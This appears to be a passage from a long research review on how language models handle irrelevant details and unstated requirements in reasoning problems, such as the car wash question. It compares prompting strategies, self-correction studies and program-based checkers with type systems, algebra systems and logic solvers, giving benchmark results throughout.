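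On ordinary GSM8K problems, the instruction lowered chain-of-thought accuracy from 60.3% to 58.8% and raised least-to-most accuracy from 59.8% to 60.3%. On SVAMP, it raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 77.6% to 78.7%. The instruction therefore did little or no harm when there was no irrelevant information to ignore. However, Shi and colleagues didn't report its effect on the 100 original problems used to create GSM-IC.

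Showing the model how to ignore a distractor worked about as well. Accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 76.8% when the solved example in the prompt contained a distractor. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved examples on GSM-NoOp, each with its own irrelevant clause, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed the same and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

### Rewriting the question

An instruction to ignore a distractor leaves the distractor in the prompt. System 2 Attention, a method from Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, removes it in two steps:

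1. The model rewrites the problem, keeping only the parts that are related to the question and useful for answering it.
2. In a new prompt, the model answers the rewritten problem without seeing the original.

In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more, so she ends up with 25. The distractor is that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat put the 1,000 into an equation and answered 328. After it rewrote the problem without Max, it answered 25.

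On GSM-IC problems with distractors on the same topic, rewriting raised this model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. With random distractors, accuracy rose by about 12 points. Just telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy. Weston and Sukhbaatar measured accuracy on the original problems only without the rewriting step, so the results don't show how often rewriting removes something the model needs.

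They did test what happens when the original text stays in the prompt, using 200 factual questions that came with a user's opinion about the answer. Accuracy was 62.8% with the original text, 80.3% with only the rewritten version, and 74.5% with both. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the last two may not differ. If the difference is real, a structured prompt has a disadvantage, because the whole problem is still in the prompt when the model lists the quantities.

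### Filtering the conditions

Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, developed a method called I³C that checks each fact before the model solves the problem. It has three steps:

1. A program splits the problem into conditions with at most one quantity each. A small language model turns each condition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program flags any condition that is too dissimilar from the question or, on average, from the other conditions.
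2. The main model is shown the problem and asked whether each flagged condition is relevant to solving it.
3. Its replies go in front of the problem, with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant conditions.

Suppose Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The first step flags Mary's height as irrelevant, but it also flags Steve's growth, which is needed to get the answer, 72. The model has to correct this in the second step, or the filter will have made a solvable problem misleading.

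The table shows percentage accuracy with an ordinary "Let's think step by step" prompt, first without I³C and then with it. SingleEq is a set of simple word problems with no irrelevant conditions.

| Problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, two steps | 70.7 → 84.7 | 87.0 → 92.7 |
| GSM-IC, more steps | 62.5 → 71.4 | 82.0 → 88.6 |
| GSM8K | 60.8 → 61.3 | 78.6 → 82.0 |
| SingleEq | 89.5 → 93.7 | 90.3 → 97.8 |

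GPT-3 gained more on the problems with distractors, as expected if the filter worked. But GPT-3.5 gained the most on SingleEq, where there was nothing to filter out. The replies from the second step probably also help by adding reasoning about the problem before the model starts to solve it. When GPT-3 had to answer GSM8K problems immediately, adding I³C raised its accuracy from 15.0% to 49.7%, which is hard to explain by filtering alone.

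Wu and colleagues also tried deleting the conditions that GPT-3.5 had judged irrelevant. This raised accuracy on two-step GSM-IC problems from 87.0% to 89.2%, but accuracy reached 92.7% when the model saw the full problem and its own replies. They attribute the difference to the deletion of useful conditions. The replies could also explain it, because they contained extra reasoning that the model didn't see after the deletion.

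Weston and Sukhbaatar found the opposite, that removing the original text worked better than keeping it. This may be because a wrong deletion does less harm in a factual question than in a word problem. A factual question can be answered without the user's opinion, but a word problem may become unsolvable if one number is missing. For word problems, then, it seems safer to label a fact as irrelevant than to remove it.

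### All quantities, or only the needed ones?

The question in I³C's second step, like a field for listing the quantities the goal requires, makes the model judge relevance before it calculates. A model that would subtract the small kiwis may also list them as necessary, so such a field can help only if the model judges relevance better when asked directly. The I³C results suggest that this sometimes happens, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare their question with an instruction to list every condition.

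The GSM-IC prompts offer some indirect evidence. When Shi and colleagues added distractors, the program prompt, which gives quantities variable names, kept only 65.5% of its original accuracy. Chain-of-thought kept 76.2%, and least-to-most, which starts from the goal and works out which smaller questions to answer, kept 82.4%. We would expect this if starting from the goal keeps distractors out. But the solved example in the program prompt names only the quantities that the solution uses, so it doesn't teach the model to list every quantity. The prompts also differ in many other ways.

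Individual answers don't always fit this explanation either. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. The distractor is that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. The least-to-most prompt starts from the goal, but the model still used the distractor. It generated a subquestion about how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months, and its final answer was $960. With the program prompt, the model never used the 10, but it still got the wrong answer, $192, because it multiplied 2 by 12 instead of dividing 12 by 2.

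A direct test would compare two prompts that differ only in whether they ask the model to list all quantities or only the needed ones. It would also need pairs of problems in which a similar clause is irrelevant in one and changes the answer in the other, because GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add only clauses that the model should ignore. For example, Oliver has 190 kiwis if five are smaller than average, but 185 if five are rotten and he throws them away.

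## Does stating the goal and its preconditions overcome everyday shortcuts?

The size of five kiwis has nothing to do with how many Oliver picked, but distance is harder to dismiss because it usually matters when someone chooses between walking and driving. In the car wash question, it doesn't matter only because the car has to be at the car wash, which the question leaves unstated. Sorting the stated facts into relevant and irrelevant ones won't reveal this requirement. The model has to supply it, and might do so if prompted to state the goal and its preconditions.

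Asking for an explanation doesn't seem to be enough. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test in which each model had to choose between walking and driving and fill in a reasoning field. According to Li and colleagues, 42 of the 53 models recommended walking on a single attempt, and only 5 answered correctly across ten attempts.

### One prompt on one question

In February 2026, the independent researcher Heejin Jo tested which part of a longer prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer "drive". The study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash 100 metres away and asked the question 20 times with each of six system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

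| System prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role (an expert adviser) | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and four headings | 17 of 20 |
| Role, headings and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, headings, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The four headings are Situation, Task, Action and Result, which job applicants often use to structure interview answers. Under Task, the model has to write what needs to be accomplished, and under Action, what would accomplish it. The facts, which included the user being at home and her Honda Civic being in the driveway, nearly give the answer away, but they helped much less than the headings did. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The last three rows differ by only one or two answers each, too few to show that the facts or the background added anything to the headings.

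Jo argues that the Task line decides the answer, because "drive" follows naturally once the model has written a line about the car. In all 17 correct responses to the prompt with only the role and headings, the Task line was mainly about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash". In the three wrong responses, it was mainly about the person. But Jo's example of such a line, "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently", also mentions the car, so mentioning the car is not enough. The model may also have already been likely to answer "drive" when it wrote a line about the car. Writing the Task line for the model and checking whether the answer changes with it would test this.

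Response length probably doesn't fully explain the headings' effect. The median response took 7.6 seconds with the role alone and 7.9 seconds with the headings, so if time is a fair guide to length, the responses were about equally long. However, Jo didn't test a plain instruction to think step by step, or headings unrelated to the goal.

After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. Without the headings, the model almost always corrected itself. With the headings, it corrected two of its three mistakes. With both the headings and the facts, it made one mistake and didn't correct it. Jo suggests that the model is less likely to abandon a wrong answer once it has written a full argument for it. That is plausible, but the prompts with headings produced only four mistakes, which is too few to tell.

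The main result is similarly limited because it comes from one question and one model, and 17 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 95%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) later got 100 correct answers out of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same short prompt, but at most 30% when the headings were part of a long prompt. Neither experiment included a version in which walking was right, such as the trip to buy a gift card, so the headings may just have made the model favour driving.

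### How much weight does the missing requirement get?

Li and colleagues varied the stated distance, showing how it combines with the unstated requirement when a model has no special prompt. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred driving, first to the car wash and then to a coffee shop. The last column gives the average difference in the score s between the two destinations' curves, where a positive s means the model prefers walking.

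| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop | Shift in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

The goal did affect the models' probabilities. Since s is a difference of log-probabilities, a shift of −2.4 multiplies the odds of "walk" against "drive" by e^−2.4, or about 0.09. But six of the seven models favored "walk" so strongly at short distances that this shift was not enough to make "drive" the more likely answer.

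GPT-OSS-120B did prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, but this was because it had only a slight preference for walking to begin with, not because the car had more influence on its answer. Its score shifted by almost the same amount as that of Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. At 10 metres from the coffee shop, GPT-OSS-120B scored +0.9, compared with +6.1 for Qwen3.5-27B.

For all seven models, the car wash curve closely followed the coffee shop curve, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. Distance therefore still influenced the answer to a question where it should have been irrelevant. The same happened with a petrol station and a tyre shop. The correlations don't prove that the requirement left the slope unchanged, because they would also be high if one curve were half as steep as the other.

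Some shortcuts were weaker. In another sweep, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, and five of six models rejected it at every price. In a third, the user had to take home a large purchase, and four of the six chose transport that could carry it, whatever the distance. Models evidently account for some requirements more easily than for the presence of a car.

### Beyond the car wash

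The same weakness appears in related questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions in 20 categories, one of which follows the car wash pattern. In one example, a boat needs repairs, the dock is 100 metres along the shore, and the model must decide whether the owner should walk or sail. The models averaged 40.0% in this category, tied for the lowest of the 20. GPT-4o got none right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%.

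Letting the models reason at length before answering raised GPT-5.4's score in this category by 13.3 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies only three. With five questions per category, at three runs each, the changes amount to two answers out of 15 for GPT-5.4 and one for Claude Opus 4.6.

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of cases with their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. It combines four kinds of cue (an option is closer, faster or cheaper, or has a name that sounds right) with five kinds of unstated constraint. The car wash question has a presence constraint, meaning that an object (here, the car) must be at the destination. The other constraints are that the chosen means can do the job, that its preconditions are met, that the business offers the service, and that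 the necessary steps and times are right.

Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On the basic items in which the constraint applied, their average accuracy was 84.2%, but only 61.5% when it was a presence constraint. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy fell from 84.3% with the weakest version to 70.0% with the strongest.

HOB also has versions without the constraint, but they differ in length from the originals by ten words on average, so the constraint isn't the only thing that changes. To measure selectivity properly, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, the set of 100 closely matched pairs that includes the couch and the lamp. In July 2026, they tested ten models on it, with seven answers per prompt. The table's first two columns show percentage accuracy on the two versions.

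| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 83.3 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 80.8 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 75.1 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 76.3 | 0.637 |
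| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 60.6 | 0.410 |

A benchmark with only the first version would overstate the performance of all ten models by 4 to 11 points compared with their balanced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first instead of fourth, because it never missed a constraint but acted on one that wasn't there 18.4% of the time. The human raters' selectivity of 0.87 is optimistic because their ratings also determined which pairs went into the set.

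The models mostly missed presence constraints, the car wash type. When one applied, they took it into account 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did so, while GPT-5.4 did 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. A prompt that made these models write such a clause themselves might help too.

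### Do the prompts make models more selective?

Li and colleagues tested this by placing one of four instructions before both versions of every question:

- **Chain-of-thought:** think step by step.
- **Preconditions:** list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be accomplished.
- **Decomposition:** break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires.
- **Absence:** imagine that the most salient resource or place is unavailable, and consider whether the answer would still accomplish the goal.

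They chose the comparisons for the first three instructions before collecting the data, and analysed the fourth separately because it hints at the difference between the two versions. The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Preconditions | Decomposition | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
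| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Half of the twelve planned comparisons were negative. Li and colleagues corrected for multiple tests with the Holm method, which requires the smallest of twelve p-values to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only the gain for DeepSeek R1 with decomposition was significant after correction (p = 0.003). Its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07, so the improvement is small even if it is real. DeepSeek R1 was also already one of the most selective models.

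Claude Opus 4.6 missed no constraints, but GPT-OSS-120B missed many. Decomposition lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points when the constraint applied, and listing preconditions lowered it by 3.1 points. So GPT-OSS-120B did better when the prompt supplied the missing fact, but not when the model had to find it.

GPT-5.4 is an even better test of Jo's idea, because almost all of its missed constraints were of the car wash type. Its accuracy when the constraint applied could have risen by about 8 points, but each of the four instructions raised it by only 0.4 points. Listing preconditions also made the model act on absent constraints 4.9 points more often.

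The absence instruction hurt performance the most. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the constraint applied, but raised over-activation by 31 points. After being told to assume that the resource was unavailable, the model often answered as if that were true.

The precondition prompt looked better on HOB. Li and colleagues counted an item as correct only if all ten answers were right, which gave the following percentages without and with the prompt:

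| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

An earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues presented the prompt as a possible remedy, based on the overall gains. Splitting the scores by whether items include the constraint shows that Llama 4 Scout got worse at the items the prompt was meant to fix, and that its gain came from items without the constraint. Li and colleagues use this result to show that an overall score can be misleading.

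Still, the prompt may have helped Llama 4 Scout. Its average over the two versions rose from about 48% to 58%, so a paired score would also have shown an improvement. GPT-5.4 improved on both versions. HOB is the weaker test, since its pairs are poorly matched and human graders often disagreed with its grading model on items without the constraint. HOB also let models answer freely, whereas CORE-100 made them pick one of two options. Li and colleagues can't say which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

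### Can both studies be right?

Jo's prompt raised accuracy by 85 points, while no prompt on CORE-100 raised selectivity by more than about 4. Accuracy and selectivity are different measures, but Jo's question was also unusually hard for the model. Without help, the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Jo used got 69% of the presence items on CORE-100 right but never answered Jo's question correctly. A prompt therefore had far more room to improve accuracy on Jo's question than on a typical question of the same kind.

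The prompts also differ. Li and colleagues did not test the four headings, nor did they test their own prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Decomposition asks for steps or resources, which a model could list as easily for a walk to the car wash as for a drive. The Task and Result headings make the model state an aim and then describe what its chosen action would lead to. That might work better, but so might rewording Li and colleagues' instructions.

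CORE-100 is nevertheless better evidence of whether such prompts make models less reliant on everyday cues in general, because it has 100 questions instead of one and would reveal whether a prompt only made models recommend driving. On this evidence, asking for preconditions or a breakdown of the goal does little for most models. Jo's headings are promising but have not been tested on pairs.

### Asking whether the task is possible at all

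A salient number can also distract from the fact that a task can't be done. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 such tasks in a benchmark called SaliTrap. In one, a worker must move 300 kg of sand, at most 8 kg at a time, using a funnel whose outlet has to stay open. The prompt gives walking speeds and transport costs and asks how many trips are needed. The right response is that the sand would run out through the outlet.

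Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining the task 54.8% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7 did so 8.8% of the time. These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already fooled a strong model. Models did worse on tasks with more numbers, although those tasks may have been harder in other ways.

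Many responses mentioned the problem and then carried on with the plan. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the problem, but they exclude responses in which it then declined. Including those responses lowers the figure to about 56%. Even that rate weakens the assumption that a model will act on a requirement once it has written it down.

The researchers tried three prompts on two models. The first is an instruction to check whether the tools, materials and conditions allow the task, and to stop if they don't. In the second, the model gives a one-sentence verdict on feasibility as Step 1, then either continues or explains the problem and stops. The third is only a warning that the question may contain an impossible premise. The table shows the percentage of the time each model avoided the trap.

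| Prompt | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 13.4 |
| Open check | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Fixed steps | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| Warning | 47.8 | 34.7 |

All three prompts helped a great deal, but the most structured one helped least. With fixed steps, GLM-5.1 raised no objection in only 0.2% of its responses and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1.2%, the lowest rates of any prompt. So the required verdict did get the models to raise the problem, but they often went on to plan the task anyway. Wu and colleagues suggest that the format sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict that did not affect the rest of the response.

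However, every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for being too quick to call a task impossible. All three prompts encourage the model to look for a reason to decline, and the benchmark can't measure how often they would make it reject an ordinary request. If the worker's funnel were replaced with a bucket that held 8 kg, 38 trips would be the right answer, and a model given a good prompt should still say so.

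## Does it matter whether the model or a program runs the check?

In SaliTrap, models often wrote that a task was impossible and then planned it anyway. The verdict was part of the model's own text, and nothing forced the rest of the response to follow it. A program outside the model can enforce a check by rejecting an answer or interrupting the response.

The two kinds of check also miss different mistakes. Suppose a model has read "more" as "add" and answered that Ben has 3.5 kg of flour. If it checks its own work, it may misread the sentence again and accept the answer. An interpreter, type checker or solver follows fixed rules, so the word "more" doesn't affect how it checks. But it checks only what the model wrote, not the original sentence, so it would accept 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 because the arithmetic is correct.

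### Can models correct themselves?

In 2023, language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

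Earlier experiments found gains from review, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The rule made the largest difference for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with it and fell to 38.1% after one review without it. A request to review an answer can itself act as a cue that something is wrong.

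Another reported gain came from better instructions. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. Similarly, the Checks heading in a structured prompt may help because it states a requirement before the model starts to write, whether or not the model later carries out the check.

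Newer models do better at self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a second attempt without outside feedback. The table shows percentage accuracy on the first and second attempts. Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE is an expert-level exam.

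| Model | SAT | BBEH (multiple choice) | HLE (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

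SAT solutions are hard to find but easy to check, since checking only requires putting the values into the formula. No model changed more than 2.1% of its SAT answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

Self-correction therefore seems to work best when a model can test its answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with a vote among several answers, so some of the gain may simply come from a second attempt. Voting did better in the 2023 experiments, where a vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2% on GSM8K and nine responses from models that debated each other scored 83.0%.

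In the flour problem, putting 3.5 kg back into the original sentence is a SAT-style check, as long as the model reads the sentence correctly the second time.

### Does it help if the mistake looks like someone else's?

A model may overlook a mistake in its own text that it would notice in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes in both places. One model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in the model's own response.

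Tsui calls this difference the blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text / accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that had no special training in long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

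Moving the check into a new prompt and presenting the answer as somebody else's may not help with mistakes that come from spurious cues, even though this result suggests it as an easy improvement. The models hadn't made the planted mistakes themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model makes a spurious-cue mistake because of the way it reads the question, and it may well read the question the same way in a new prompt.

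Longer checks aren't necessarily better either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy goes down as their self-correction text gets longer, although harder problems probably also lead to longer corrections.

### Checking one claim at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, tried to make a model's checks more reliable by splitting each solution into single claims. They asked the model whether each claim was correct, given the problem and the claims it had already accepted. The model answered yes or no three times for each claim, and they used the majority answer.

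They tested this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the model recognises a correct solution and how often it locates the first mistake in a wrong one. Qwen2.5-32B scored 45.2 when it checked whole solutions, 54.9 when it gave one yes-or-no answer per claim, 61.4 when it gave three, and 69.0 when it could also reason about each claim.

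The F1 score makes the improvement look larger than it is. On olympiad problems, checking claims separately raised the share of mistakes the model located from 22.4% to 55.8%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it recognised from 90.0% to 69.3%. F1, the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, rose by 26 points, while their simple average rose by only 6. So the model had partly just become more likely to call a step wrong.

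The method also doesn't help every model. Llama-3.3-70B scored the same on average with the method as with a vote among eight checks of the whole solution, and on GSM8K it did worse with the method at both recognising correct solutions and locating mistakes.

### Letting a program calculate

The code prompts tested on GSM-Symbolic are a form of program-aided prompting, in which the model writes a program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. PAL and Program of Thoughts, both published in 2023, work this way.

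Running a program removes calculation mistakes and also exposes undefined variables. If the program uses `ben_grams` before giving it a value, Python stops with an error message, whereas a model writing ordinary text could carry on with a quantity it never worked out.

But the following program runs without any error:

```python
ana_grams = 3000
excess_over_ben_grams = 500
ben_grams = ana_grams + excess_over_ben_grams
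```

It gives 3,500 because the model chose the wrong operation and the interpreter ran the code as written. The interpreter would also accept `ana_grams = 3`, since the word "grams" in a variable name doesn't affect the calculation.

Earlier results fit this division. Code helped phi-2 with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, but on GSM-IC, where the difficulty was choosing the right numbers, the program prompt lost a larger share of its accuracy than the chain-of-thought prompt did.

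### Types as a certificate

A type checker can reject some programs that an interpreter would run. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* uses the Curry–Howard correspondence to treat a program that passes the type checker as a proof, so a model's solution could come with a certificate that anyone can check mechanically.

In the experiment, GPT-5 turned each problem into a short program that listed the given numbers, the operations and the answer. A checker then applied rules such as these:

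- Every number has a numeric type, such as integer or fraction, and a unit, such as "count" or "dollars".
- Addition and subtraction require two numbers with the same unit.
- A count times a count is a count, and a number times dollars is dollars.
- Nothing may be divided by dollars.
- A chain of valid steps must connect the given numbers to the answer.

Suppose a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 berries and 67 individual berries. The program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. Every number is a count and both steps lead to the answer, so the solution passes the check.

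The checker has a relaxed and a strict setting. The relaxed setting requires only that 30% of the steps meet their basic conditions and that a chain leads to the answer. It ignores units, yet it produced the best overall score, 69.8%. The strict setting requires 80% of the steps to meet their conditions and 80% of the operations to obey the unit rules, and it also checks that the numbers are consistent. The solutions it accepted were correct more often (91.6%, compared with 87.2% for the relaxed setting), but its overall score was 54.3%.

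The scores are low mainly because many problems had no solution that passed, so the method gave no answer, which counts as a failure. With the relaxed setting, it answered 140 of the 199 problems and got 139 right, for a score of 69.8%. With the strict setting, it answered 112 and got 108 right. The certified answers were therefore very reliable, but many problems went unanswered. Most of those problems were probably not too hard for GPT-5, since GPT-4 had already solved 95.5% of a GSM8K sample in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

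Some solutions are hard to assign types to because they leave steps unstated or rely on common sense, and others failed for technical reasons, such as output that ended too early. The rules also reject some correct solutions. In one example, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program labelled the 60 as a count, so 500 − 60 broke the unit rule, and the strict setting rejected the correct total of $940. The ban on dividing by dollars would also reject dividing $12 by $3 to find how many $3 loaves someone can buy with $12.

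It is unclear how much the type check itself contributed. Accuracy reportedly fell to 41.2% without it, and to 35.7% when all solutions could vote, whether or not they had passed. The 35.7% figure doesn't fit the others. If 63.5% of all solutions are correct and each problem has three, then at least 45% of the problems must have two or more correct solutions, and a majority vote would get all of those right. The solutions counted also add up to 1,200, but three solutions for each of 199 problems would make 597, so the figures may come from different sets of runs.

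A more basic limitation is that a certificate proves only that the answer matches its type. Here the types require only a number with a certain unit, so an answer with a sign error still passes. A more informative type could require "a mass m such that m + 500 g = 3,000 g", which would rule out 3,500 g. But the model would have to write that type itself, and it could misread the sentence again.

### Enforcing types during generation

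Software can prevent type errors while the model writes, instead of rejecting finished programs. Type-constrained code generation, a form of constrained decoding, blocks any token that could no longer lead to a well-typed program. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes two related systems: PICARD, which blocks tokens that would make a database query invalid, and Monitor-Guided Decoding, which restricts code completions by analysing the code without running it.

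A program for the flour problem could treat kilograms and grams as separate types. If Ana's flour is in kilograms and the difference is in grams, the program won't let the model add or subtract them until it converts one. This avoids one weakness of *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, because the model can't finish a solution that breaks the type rules.

However, blocking one wrong continuation doesn't make the right one more likely than the remaining wrong ones. If the model can't add kilograms to grams, it might declare both numbers as grams and write 3 for Ana's flour. The program would then pass the type check and return 503. Even a type system that distinguished amounts from differences would let the model either add a difference to an amount or subtract it. Constraints of this kind can also lower accuracy, as can required formats in general.

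### Checking equations as they appear

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer's own method doesn't restrict how the model writes. A program extracts equations from the text during generation and passes them to a computer algebra system, which compares the two sides numerically. If an equation contains variables, the system tries several values for them. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and runs while the model continues to write.

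When an equation fails the check, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after it and adds a short message. The message marks the line as wrong and gives the two values that disagree, such as −0.193147 and 0.140186, but not the correct step. The model then continues from there. The program can interrupt each answer up to three times.

They tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each. They ran the same check on the uninterrupted answers afterwards to find out which ones the program would have flagged.

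| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 → 68.0 | 53–55% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 → 48.2 | 41–42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 → 24.8 | 21–22% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy barely changed on the remaining answers, as expected, because the program didn't interrupt them. The method made responses only 6% to 7% longer. Some of the gain may come from the message's first word, "Wait", which made Tsui's models correct planted mistakes. Elimelech and colleagues compare their method only with uninterrupted generation. Sending the same kind of message after randomly chosen equations would show how much of the gain comes from finding real mistakes.

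The gains came mostly from problems that a model could already solve some of the time. Problems were sorted by the number of correct answers in four uninterrupted attempts, and accuracy was measured on a fifth. For Qwen3-30B, problems with one to three correct answers provided about 82% of the total gain. The method therefore seems to help with occasional mistakes. The check would be unlikely to help a model that always reads "more" as "add", because that model would get the flour problem wrong every time.

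The program would probably not check the relevant line, because it avoids false alarms by skipping equations that look like definitions, those with a single symbol on one side. It would skip "b = 3000 + 500" and approve both "3000 + 500 = 3500" and "3 + 500 = 503". Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that the program can fail to detect a misread problem, and that it may reject equations that are true only under the assumptions of a particular problem. For example, √(x²) = x is true only if x isn't negative.

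### Checking steps with a logic solver

Many arguments contain no equations. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check these with a logic solver, one step at a time:

1. The model writes a step with its premises, any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion.
2. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formal logic.
3. The solver looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case can exist, the conclusion follows.
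4. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the premises come from the problem and whether the assumption is acceptable.
5. If the step scores too low, the model rewrites it with a report of what went wrong.

The number of rewrites is limited, and if none of them passes, the best version stays in the solution.

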